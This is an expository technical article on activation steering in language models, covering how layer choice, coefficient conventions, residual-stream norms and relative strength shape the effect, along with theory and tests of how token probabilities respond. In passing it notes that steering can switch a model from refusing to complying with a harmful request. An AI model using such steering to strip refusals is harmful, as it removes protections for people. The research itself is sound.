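# Sensitivity of activation steering to layer choice and intervention strength

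## Activation steering and its two settings

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. The user finds a direction that corresponds to a behaviour or concept, such as flattery, anger or weddings, and adds a vector pointing in that direction to the activations as the model generates text. The model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, don't change, so the effect ends when the user stops adding the vector. Researchers have steered models towards or away from refusing requests, flattering people and making things up. The vectors take little computation to make. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) produced one for a model with seven billion parameters in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor.

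Steering with a vector requires choosing the layer at which to add it and the coefficient by which to multiply it beforehand. The result depends heavily on both. A small coefficient may have no visible effect, while a large one may produce gibberish. Settings that work well for one prompt, behaviour or model can fail for another.

### From tokens to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Researchers did much of the early steering work on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and 1,600 entries in each vector. The seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 32 layers.

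Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. Each part uses the vector to compute an update and adds the update to it, so a token's vector is always the sum of its starting value and all the updates so far. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one point in the computation is an activation. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final token's activation into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

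Since every layer works on a sum, a vector added from outside reaches the later layers in the same way as an update from an earlier layer. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, were surprised that adding such a vector gave sensible results, because nothing in GPT-2's training had prepared the model for it. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space, so moving an activation along one of these directions strengthens the corresponding concept.

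### The intervention

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the operation as

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

Here **h** is the residual stream for one token at the chosen layer ℓ, **v** is the steering vector, with the same number of entries as **h**, and α is the coefficient. With α = 0 the model runs as usual. A positive α pushes it towards the behaviour and a negative α away from it. For example, Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether people should eat only dessert. With a sycophancy vector added at layer 13, the model's answer was that this is a great idea when α = 2 and that desserts are unhealthy when α = −2.

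α means little by itself because its effect depends on the lengths of **v** and the original **h**. For example, doubling the length of **v** and halving α gives the same intervention. Some later work therefore reports relative strength (η), the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer.

The formula covers one token, so the user must also decide which tokens to steer, and papers differ in which they choose. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the end of the user's prompt. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) add it only at the last token. Turner and colleagues add theirs only at the start of the prompt. They found that adding it further along gave a stronger effect, but that altering the last position reliably broke the syntax. Two papers can therefore report the same layer and coefficient but apply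 quite different amounts of steering.

### Where the vector comes from

Most steering vectors are differences of means. The researcher runs the model on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that don't, records the activations at one layer, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other. The best-known version is the method of Panickssery and colleagues, contrastive activation addition (CAA). It starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which displays the behaviour. One such question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents; the answer that accepts the change counts as "corrigible", meaning willing to accept correction. Each question goes through the model twice, once with the letter of the matching answer appended and once with the letter of the opposite answer. The vector for layer *L*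 is the average difference between the activations at those letters:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \left[ \mathbf{a}_L(p, c_p) - \mathbf{a}_L(p, c_n) \right]$$

*D* is the set of questions, *p* is the text of a question, and *c<sub>p</sub>* and *c<sub>n</sub>* are the matching and opposite letters. The two runs differ only in the letter, so the subtraction cancels the effect of the question's wording. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces the noise from individual pairs.

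The choice of negative examples also matters. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish a contrastive set, which expresses the opposite of the concept, from a random set, which merely lacks it. The two sets produce different vectors for nominally the same concept.

The other common kind of steering vector comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few for each activation. Each direction is called a latent, and many latents correspond to a recognisable concept. For each activation, the SAE also computes a value for every latent, which measures how much of that direction is present. Taimeskhanov and colleagues credit Bricken and colleagues (2023) with showing that these directions can steer a model, and Templeton and colleagues (2024) with demonstrating it on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial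 model from Anthropic. They also note that SAEs are hard to train.

With an SAE latent, the user can either add a fixed amount of its direction, as with a difference of means, or clamp the latent, which means holding its value at a chosen level whatever the text. Suppose a latent's value is 0 on one token, 2 on the next and 8 on a third. Steering with a coefficient of 5 adds 5 units of the direction each time. Clamping at 5 adds 5 units on the first token and 3 on the second, and subtracts 3 on the third. The change from clamping thus depends on the latent's existing value, so a clamped value of 5 isn't comparable to a coefficient of 5. Clamping still requires the user to choose a layer and a level.

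### An early example

Turner and colleagues built each vector from a single pair of prompts, without averaging. In one example with GPT-2-XL, they fed "Anger" to the model, recorded the residual stream as it entered layer 20, did the same with "Calm", and subtracted the second recording from the first. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient of +10. Then they ran the model on the prompt "I think you're" and added the scaled difference to the residual stream entering layer 20, near the start of the prompt. The unsteered model had continued the prompt with "right. I'm just not sure how to get there," while the steered model produced a string of obscene insults.

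Turner and colleagues found their settings by grid search, usually over coefficients from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24. They used layer 20 and a coefficient of +10 for anger, but nothing about anger predicts those values. They also tried different prompt pairs until they found some that worked. The "Love" vector worked best at layer 6, and a vector for conspiracy theories at layer 23. One pair of sentences about weddings produced fluent wedding talk in one demonstration and broken English in another, where the coefficient was +100. The showcase completions are the most compelling of three for each vector, so they are evidence that steering can work at these settings but little evidence of how often it does.

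### Measuring success and damage

The simplest measure of success uses questions with two possible answers. If *y<sub>+</sub>* is the answer that shows the target behaviour and *y<sub>−</sub>* the other one, the log-probability difference is

$$m = \log p(y_+) - \log p(y_-)$$

*m* is positive when the model favours the target answer. If the model gives the target answer a probability of 0.6 and the other answer 0.3, then *m* = log 2, or about 0.69.

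Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to *m* against the coefficient. Gadgil and colleagues, who take the measure from Tan and colleagues (2024), fit the line to values of *m* at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. If *m* rises evenly from −1 to +2 over that range, the steerability is 1. A negative slope means that steering moves the model away from the target, and an input for which this happens is called anti-steerable. Researchers can compute the slope for each input separately, so they can report the share of inputs that respond in the intended direction as well as the average. The slope is a crude summary, though, because a response that rises and then falls within the range can have a slope near zero.

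Free text has to be measured differently, usually by having a second language model score it. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they displayed. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for three separate scores from 0 to 100. The score for the target trait measures success, while the scores for coherence (whether the answer is fluent and makes sense as a whole) and relevance to the question measure damage.

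Damage also has measures that need no judge. Cross-entropy is the model's average surprise at real text:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid c_i)$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the token that actually came next after the context *c<sub>i</sub>*. Higher values mean a worse language model. Some papers report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the cross-entropy. The choice of text makes a difference here. When Turner and colleagues added a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL, perplexity on sentences about weddings fell to 0.875 times its normal value, while on unrelated sentences it stayed at 0.994 times normal. The steered model had become better at predicting wedding text, so a damage test on that text alone would have been misleading.

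Benchmarks test whether the steered model retains its knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, taking ten from each of its 57 subjects and recording the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They found some variation but no significant effect. Turner and colleagues tested the wedding vector on nearly 30,000 fill-in-the-blank facts and found a negligible effect. These results suggest that steering leaves knowledge largely intact, but both tests measure only a single token of output, so they could not detect a model that answers correctly and then becomes incoherent two sentences later.

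A search that only minimises damage will usually end at a coefficient of zero, while one that only maximises the behaviour can end at a coefficient where the text is already poor. Bas and Novak's results for an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 show why both need measuring. Judged by personality trait scores alone, steering would seem better than prompting the same model to play the part, averaging 90.8 against 87.9. Across all 50 behaviours in the study, however, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, against roughly 80 and 88 for prompted answers.

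Two-answer questions are especially likely to miss degraded text, because the model can only choose between A and B. Panickssery and colleagues used such questions to choose their layer. They did not find that larger coefficients degraded the text, as judged by GPT-4 and human readers, until they turned to open-ended answers, so they limited the range of coefficients there.

### The search problem

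The possible settings form a grid of layers and coefficients, and each cell requires its own evaluation. The seven coefficients that Gadgil and colleagues use and the 32 layers of the smaller Llama 2 give 224 cells for each behaviour. Evaluating a cell on two-answer questions takes fairly little compute, since the model only has to score the answers. Generating free text takes much more. To compare layers for one wedding vector, on one prompt and at one coefficient, Turner and colleagues generated 200 completions at each of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers, or 9,600 in all.

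Researchers therefore tend to search only part of the grid. Bas and Novak fixed the layer at 15 and varied the coefficient from 1 to 20. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer, but only at coefficients of −1 and 1, and tested other strengths afterwards. This shortcut is sensible if the best layer is the same at every strength. Otherwise, a sweep at a coefficient of 1 will miss a layer that needs a coefficient of 3.

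Even a complete search finds the best layer and strength only for the prompts, behaviour and model it tested. Turner and colleagues conceded that having two free settings made their method harder to use than prompting, but reported that the settings were stable enough to reuse for a given model and for concepts of similar abstraction. Gadgil and colleagues, who searched separately for each input, found that the best layer varied between inputs even for a single behaviour. The two findings are compatible, since a reused setting can be adequate without being the best, but a search on one set of prompts doesn't show how much worse the setting will be on the next.

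## What a steering coefficient measures

A coefficient of 8 may change the activations only slightly at one layer but greatly at another, because the lengths of the steering vector and of the activation both vary. A vector's length, which most papers call its norm and write as ‖**v**‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### The length of the steering vector

When a steering vector is a difference of means, a coefficient of 1 shifts an activation by the gap between the two averages. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, made CAA vectors for seven behaviours in four models of seven or eight billion parameters, and found that their lengths varied with both behaviour and layer. To remove the variation between behaviours, Raj rescaled all seven vectors at a layer to their mean length. Suppose a sycophancy vector has length 3 and a refusal vector has length 6. A coefficient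 of 2 adds a vector of length 6 for sycophancy and 12 for refusal. If both vectors are first rescaled to their mean length of 4.5, the same coefficient adds a vector of length 9 for each.

### The length of the residual stream

The residual stream usually gets longer with depth because every layer adds a vector to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for this. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so the sum has a length of about √L after L layers. When L is large, another vector of length 1 changes the sum very little. To have a real influence, a later layer has to add a vector comparable in length to the stream itself, so the vectors that layers add also grow with depth.

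If every layer adds a vector perpendicular to the residual stream and 30% as long, the stream's length grows exponentially, by a factor of √(1 + 0.3²), or about 1.044, per layer. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a similar average rate in GPT-2-XL, about 1.045 per layer. At that rate, the stream becomes about 2.1 times longer between layers 6 and 23, which were the best layers for Turner and colleagues' "Love" and conspiracy vectors, respectively. A vector of fixed length would therefore be less than half as large relative to the stream at layer 23 as at layer 6.

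Other models have different profiles. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the stream's length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the range of layers it analysed. Growth can also be uneven within a model. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) found that the length in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grew rapidly in the early layers, was stable in the middle and rose steeply near the output. In a two-billion-parameter model in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the length rose from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24, where a fixed set of coefficients stopped working. A coefficient tuned in the middle of a network may therefore work at the next layer with little change, but one tuned near the output may not.

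### Relative strength

Relative strength puts the two lengths together:

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha| \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}{r}$$

Here *r* is the mean length of the unsteered residual stream at the chosen layer, which the user can estimate by running the model on ordinary prompts. With a steering vector of length 1 and a coefficient of 8, η is 0.80 at a layer where *r* is 10, 0.53 where *r* is 15, and 0.27 where *r* is 30. To apply the same relative push of 0.80 at all three layers, the user would need coefficients of 8, 12 and 24.

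The ratio matters more than the absolute size because of how the next layer reads the stream. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, point out that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all apply an operation called RMSNorm before each attention and feed-forward part:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{\mathbf{h}}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert} \odot \mathbf{g}$$

*d* is the number of entries in **h**, and **g** is a learned set of scaling factors, one per entry. Dividing by ‖**h**‖ removes the overall length, so the added vector affects the next part's input only by changing the activation's direction. If **h** and the added vector both became twice as long, that input would not change.

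When the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation, η fixes the change in direction: the activation turns by an angle of arctan η. The three values in the example correspond to turns of about 39, 28 and 15 degrees. Real activations often point partly towards or away from the steering vector already, and then the same η turns them by different amounts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, work out the coefficient a token needs. For a steering vector of length 1, let *c* be the cosine of the angle between it and the activation, and γ the cosine the user wants afterwards. Then

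$$\frac{\alpha}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert} = \frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c$$

A token that starts at *c* = 0.2 needs a push of 0.37 times its own length to reach γ = 0.5, while a token that starts at −0.2 needs a push of 0.77 times its length. Aparin and Gaintseva also set one coefficient so that the average token reached the target, but individual tokens still ended up spread widely around it.

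Their other results support measuring the push by direction. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations in seven models. Rescaling every activation to the same length barely reduced the probes' accuracy, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

#### Choosing *r*

The mean activation length is a fair summary of a layer only if the activations there have similar lengths. The usual measure of spread is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports values between 2.5% and 7.3% in four models, using the last token of each prompt in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual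 Streams* (2026) also reports tightly clustered lengths in seven models, including Gemma models, on 40 prompts per model.

Aparin and Gaintseva sampled ten kinds of text, from news to computer code. Three-quarters of the way through the network, the standard deviation of activation length at the last prompt token averaged 8.0% of the mean in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 7.2% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but 52.7% in Gemma-2-9B-it. They suspect that Gemma's extra normalisation steps cause the greater variation. If a layer's activations have a mean length of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, those one standard deviation below and above the mean have lengths of 50 and 150. An added vector of length 20 then has a relative strength of 0.40 for the shorter activation and 0.13 for the longer one, but the formula gives 0.20 for the layer because it uses the mean length.

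In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have a far longer activation than the others, even when the others are similar in length. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all prompt tokens, the variation in length rose to 140% in the Llama model and 479% in the Qwen model. Including the first token in *r* makes the mean too large for ordinary tokens, so η understates the push they receive. Among generated tokens, the variation was only 12.5% and 11.0%, so they are better tokens for measuring *r* when steering during generation.

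### Conventions for stating a coefficient

Papers use at least five conventions for the steering coefficient, and the same number means something different in each. The table assumes a positive coefficient and, for an SAE latent, a direction of length 1.

| What the number α means | Length of the added vector | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the raw steering vector | α‖**v**‖ | α‖**v**‖ / *r* |
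| Multiple of a steering vector rescaled to length 1 | α | α / *r* |
| Multiple of an SAE latent's maximum activation, *a*<sub>max</sub> | α*a*<sub>max</sub> | α*a*<sub>max</sub> / *r* |
| Fraction of the current token's length | α‖**h**‖ | α |
| Rotation angle | Depends on the starting angle | No fixed conversion |

**Raw vectors.** Panickssery and colleagues and Turner and colleagues both multiply the difference vector by the coefficient without rescaling it first. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes this as the usual practice and criticizes it because the size of the push then depends unpredictably on both the vector and the model. For the same vector, layer, model and token positions, a coefficient of 2 gives twice the push of a coefficient of 1. But coefficients from different setups aren't directly comparable, so Panickssery and colleagues' 2 for sycophancy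 may have been a larger or a smaller push than Turner and colleagues' 10 for anger.

Rescaling the steering vector to length 1 makes the coefficient equal to the length added. Coefficients can then be compared between behaviours steered at the same layer of the same model, but comparing them across layers or models also requires knowing *r* for each.

The coefficient for an SAE latent can be stated as a multiple of the latent's maximum activation on a large sample of text. This measures how far the intervention goes beyond the latent's ordinary range, but it doesn't account for the norm of the residual stream, *r*. Suppose *r* is 200 and two latents with unit-norm decoder vectors have maximums of 40 and 5. Adding twice the maximum gives an η (the added vector's norm divided by *r*) of 0.40 for the first and 0.05 for the second. If a latent is clamped instead, calculating η also requires its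 current activation.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) multiply a unit vector by a fraction of each token's current length, trying fractions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This sets η directly for every token, which avoids relying on a mean length that fits few of them. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* uses a fraction of the layer's length. The two methods give nearly the same strength where token lengths are tightly clustered, but in a model like Gemma-2-9B-it they can differ severalfold on a given token.

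**Rotation angles.** Some methods rotate the activation instead of adding a fixed vector. The angle doesn't depend on length, but it does depend on the reference point. Vu and Nguyen rotate activations *to* a stated position within a fixed plane. At 20° Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused a harmful request, and at 200° it complied. Aparin and Gaintseva also test a method that rotates activations *by* a stated amount towards the steering vector, so 20° means different things in the two papers.

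Coefficients on the same scale can also control different operations. Xenos and colleagues compare their method with two others whose strength also runs from 0 to 1, but they warn that these settings aren't directly comparable. In those two methods, the strength sets a blend between the original activation and a transformed version. A strength of 1 therefore replaces the activation completely, whereas in the additive methods it adds a vector as long as the activation itself.

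A reader can convert any additive coefficient to η if the paper gives the vector's length and a suitable *r*, but η does not account for how many tokens the user steers.

### Same relative strength, different effect

Dividing by *r* removes differences of scale, but interventions of equal relative strength can still have very different effects. Raj compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, using 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and coefficient that had worked on validation questions, and 20 random vectors for each. On new two-answer questions, the steering vectors moved the probability of the target answer in the intended direction by 12.4 percentage points on average. The random vectors barely moved it in any of the four models, although η was identical.

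The effect of a given η also depends on depth. In another experiment, Raj held η at 0.20 and steered at seven depths, from a quarter to three-quarters of the way through each model. At each depth, Raj steered for one behaviour and measured the change in another, for all 42 ordered pairs. The average change, ignoring its sign, was about 3.6 percentage points near a fractional depth of 0.42 and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths. The same relative strength therefore had two to six times as much effect near 0.42 as at the other depths. The layers after that point may respond more strongly to a change made there, but Raj computed a new vector at each depth, so some of the difference may come from better vectors. The experiment measured spillover between behaviours, and the effect on the steered behaviour could vary differently with depth.

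The best strength also differs between models after normalising. For steering with a difference of means on TruthfulQA, Xenos and colleagues selected strengths of 0.7 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.6 in Qwen3-8B and 0.4 in Gemma-2-9B. Each value was the same on both splits of the data, so chance in the selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though each model also had its own steering layer. The selected strengths varied even more between concepts. On 50 concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they ranged in the Llama model from 0.1, for concepts including words about fishing, to 1.0, for references to accountability. This range probably overstates the real variation, because differences of means did poorly on AxBench overall, and when no strength works well, the highest-scoring one is close to arbitrary.

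Part of the problem may be that an activation's length doesn't show how it is distributed over the entries. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* notes that the distribution is uneven. Suppose an activation has length 100 and one entry has the value 90, so the remaining entries have a combined length of about 44. A steering vector of length 20 that doesn't change the large entry has an η of 0.20, but it is 0.46 times as long as the rest of the activation.

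Relative strength is a better guide to damage. Across 56 steered settings, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 between η and the rise in cross-entropy on Wikipedia text, where 1 would mean that the settings fall in the same order on both measures. Within single models, the rank correlation ranged from 0.56 in Llama 2 to 0.91 in Llama 3.1. The ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was 0.63 across all models but at least 0.71 within each one. This pattern would be expected if cross-entropy rises with η at a different rate in each model, in which case an η that does little harm in one model could be harmful in another.

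## How the output changes as steering strength rises

Relative strength measures the size of a push, but users also need to know how that push changes the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived this effect for a simplified language model in which every next-token probability is an exact function of the coefficient α. Their results explain much of how real models behave as α rises, including why many words become more likely and then less likely again.

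### The simplified model

In the simplified model, each context (the text so far) has its own vector **h**, and a matrix **W** turns that vector directly into the token scores for the softmax. The model has no attention or stack of layers, and training can set each context's vector to whatever value best predicts the next token. The justification is that large language models are flexible enough to fit almost any training data, so the analysis can ignore how they do it.

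In the training data, every token belongs to exactly one concept, and every context contains tokens from only one concept. In one example the concepts are lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters, so "aab" is a lower-case context, but the next letter can be of any kind. Each token has the same probability after every context of its own concept, and a single lower probability after all other contexts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that the trained model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the data.

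They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words. The assumption of perfect training is easier to defend within the simplified setting, because the simplified model they trained on data from that setting reached a cross-entropy of 1.3318, against a theoretical minimum of 1.3317.

The steering vector is a difference of means over *q* positive contexts, *P*, and *q* negative contexts, *N*. For each token *z*, the analysis depends on a single number, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the token's log-odds:

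$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in P} \log p(z \mid c_i) - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in N} \log p(z \mid c_i)$$

*M*(*z*) is the token's average log-probability after positive contexts minus its average after negative ones. A token with a probability of 0.30 after every positive context and 0.03 after every negative one has an *M* of log 10, or about 2.3. Under the assumptions above, *M* is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token. It is negative only if some of the negative contexts share the token's concept. Using negative contexts from the opposite concept therefore gives that concept's words a negative *M*, while words that belong to neither concept have an *M* of zero.

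### How steering reweights the tokens

Since **W** is linear, adding α**v** to a context's vector adds α**Wv** to its scores. **Wv** is the average of the scores after positive contexts minus the average after negative ones. Each score equals the token's log-probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, and the softmax ignores shared constants. So steering in effect adds α*M*(*z*) to the log-probability of each token, which multiplies its probability by e^(α*M*(*z*)). The softmax then rescales the results to add up to 1:

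$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Suppose a user steers towards joy, and the prompt "Today I feel" has only four possible next tokens. The numbers here are invented.

| Next token | *M* | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecstatic | 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| happy | 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
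| good | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.06 | under 0.01 |
| tired | −1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

At α = 1, "ecstatic" has a weight of 0.01 × e³, or about 0.20, and "tired" has a weight of 0.80 × e⁻¹, or about 0.29. The four weights add up to 1.04, and dividing each one by that sum gives the probabilities in the table.

"Good" and "happy" both rise and then fall. The reason is that tokens compete for a fixed total, so a token gains only while its *M* is above the average. The derivative of its probability is

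$$\frac{d p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\bigl(M(z) - \bar{M}_\alpha\bigr)$$

where *M̄*<sub>α</sub> is the average *M* of all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. As steering moves probability towards tokens with a high *M*, this average keeps rising. In the example it is −0.6 without steering, 1.0 at α = 1 and 2.5 at α = 2. It passes 0.5 near α = 0.8, where "good" peaks at a probability of 0.25, and passes 2 near α = 1.5, where "happy" peaks at 0.37. "Ecstatic" has the highest *M*, so the average never overtakes it and its probability never stops rising. "Tired" has the lowest *M* and falls throughout.

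This is the first of three theorems that Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove. Every token's probability rises to a single peak and then declines, except for the tokens with the highest or lowest *M*. Off-target tokens peak at lower coefficients than target tokens because their *M* is lower. The peaks also vary between contexts because the average *M* depends on the probabilities before steering.

### The target concept and the damage

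Under the second theorem, the total probability of a concept's tokens always rises with α and follows an S-curve. In the example, the three tokens with positive *M* make up the target concept. Their total probability is 0.04 at α = −1, 0.20 without steering, 0.42 at α = 0.5, 0.72 at α = 1 and 0.98 at α = 2.

The curve is S-shaped because steering multiplies the odds, which are the probability of the target concept divided by the probability of everything else. Multiplying very small or very large odds barely changes the probability. As α increases, the logarithm of the odds rises at a rate equal to the average *M* of the target tokens minus the average *M* of the rest. This rate would be constant if all the target tokens shared one value of *M* and all the other tokens shared another. In the example, it increases from 1.9 without steering to 3.5 at α = 2 because "ecstatic" gradually displaces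 the weaker joy words.

Increasing α from 2 to 4 adds less than 0.02 to the probability of the joy concept, but it raises the probability of "ecstatic" from 0.60 to 0.93, which removes most of the variety in how the model expresses joy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore expect a favourable range of coefficients, in which target tokens dominate but several of them still have appreciable probability.

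A concept whose tokens have the lowest *M* values loses probability steadily as α rises. If a concept's tokens all have *M* values strictly between the highest and lowest, its probability falls to zero at very large positive or negative α. The paper's text describes a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives zero. Park and colleagues (2024) had predicted, from stronger assumptions, that off-target concepts would keep a constant probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that this can hold for concepts whose directions are nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, but not for those that overlap with it.

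The third theorem gives the rise in cross-entropy for small α:

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j \, \mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

Here π<sub>j</sub> is the share of the training data that has context *c<sub>j</sub>*, and Var<sub>j</sub>(*M*) is the variance of *M* over the unsteered model's next-token probabilities. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so the slope is zero at α = 0. If the joy example were the only context, the variance would be 0.71, and the formula would give a rise of about 0.0035 at α = 0.1 and 0.014 at α = 0.2, so doubling a small coefficient quadruples the rise. The approximation is poor by α = 1, where the formula gives 0.35 but the exact rise is 0.65.

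In this model, a vector that gives every token the same *M* doesn't change the output. Steering requires *M* to differ between tokens, and any such difference makes the average prediction worse. This result applies to text drawn from the training distribution, so it doesn't conflict with the improvement that Turner and colleagues saw on sentences about weddings.

### Tests on real models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models and twelve concepts. The models ranged from a one-layer network with nine million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and the concepts included joy, evil, lying and medicine. For each concept, another model wrote 500 texts as positive examples. In the main experiments, the negative examples were 500 texts that the model under test generated from an empty prompt. The researchers added the steering vector at every token of the prompt, usually in a middle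 layer.

The researchers plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most probable at α = 200. Most rose and then fell, and a few rose throughout, as the theorem predicts. The tokens also suited their concepts. Steering towards joy favoured words such as "happiness" and "laughter", and steering towards medicine favoured "cardiovascular" and "clinical". The pattern held when they used only ten texts in each set or steered only the last token. But choosing tokens by their probability at α = 200 mostly selects target tokens, so the plots give little evidence on whether off-target tokens peak earlier. When the researchers steered early layers, the dominant tokens were often unrelated to the concept.

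A more serious mismatch is that, in the theory, the tokens with the highest *M* dominate at large α, but in real models this was generally true only for steering at the final layer. In middle layers, the theory therefore gives the right shape for the curves, but *M* does not reliably predict which tokens will dominate.

To test the S-curve, the researchers generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether each completion expressed the concept. They told it to accept any related word, even in text that made no sense, so the curves measure whether the concept appears, not how good the writing is. Most of the curves in the main results were S-shaped. Over the full set of models, concepts and layers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the prediction as "more often true than false". The curves were less regular for lying than for joy, erratic at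 early layers, and less consistent for Llama 2 than for the other models.

Some curves dipped in the middle. One cause was that, over a range of strengths, a hyphen or full stop could become the most probable token, and the output degenerated. Scoring errors by the judge were another cause. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, small coefficients produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judge prompt with examples of what not to count removed most of this early rise. The researchers wrote that prompt after seeing the dip, so the improved curve supports the theory less strongly than it would have with the original prompt.

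The prediction about cross-entropy matched the results best. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose on both sides of α = 0 in every model, though it levelled off at very large strengths. MMLU scores fell as the researchers increased the strength of the evil vector. Panickssery and colleagues found no significant effect on MMLU, which is compatible with this drop if they used coefficients in the flat region near zero.

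#### A second route to the S-curve

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reached a similar curve from a different starting point. They treat a model's tendency to show a behaviour as a belief, which both steering and examples in the prompt can change. If *p* is the probability of the target answer, their equation amounts to

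$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a\alpha + b + E$$

where *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, *b* is the model's initial tendency and *E* is the evidence from the examples. *E* grows more slowly than the number of examples. A straight line in the log of the odds is an S-curve in the probability.

The equation shows why a coefficient that works on one prompt can be too small for another. With *a* = 2, a target answer that starts at a probability of 0.20 reaches 0.50 at α = 0.7. One that starts at 0.01 needs α = 2.3 to reach 0.50, even though each unit of α adds the same amount to the log of the odds on both prompts.

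Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and with up to 128 examples in the prompt. Its predictions for coefficients left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The fit covers only coefficients from −3 to 3 for three of the traits and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. The relation broke down outside a limited range, and the researchers confined the main analysis to strengths at which the response kept rising. The correlation is therefore good evidence for the S-curve only at moderate strengths. In some other models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

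### Why small coefficients can seem to do nothing

Steering can change token probabilities substantially before a reader would notice any difference in the output. In the joy example, a coefficient of 0.25 raises the probability of "ecstatic" from 0.01 to 0.024, but a user who sampled the next token 32 times would still have a 46% chance of never seeing it. If the model always picked the most probable token, it would continue with "tired" until the coefficient reached about 1, then switch to "happy". The output would change suddenly even though every probability had changed smoothly. Log-probabilities show the effect of a small coefficient much sooner than samples do.

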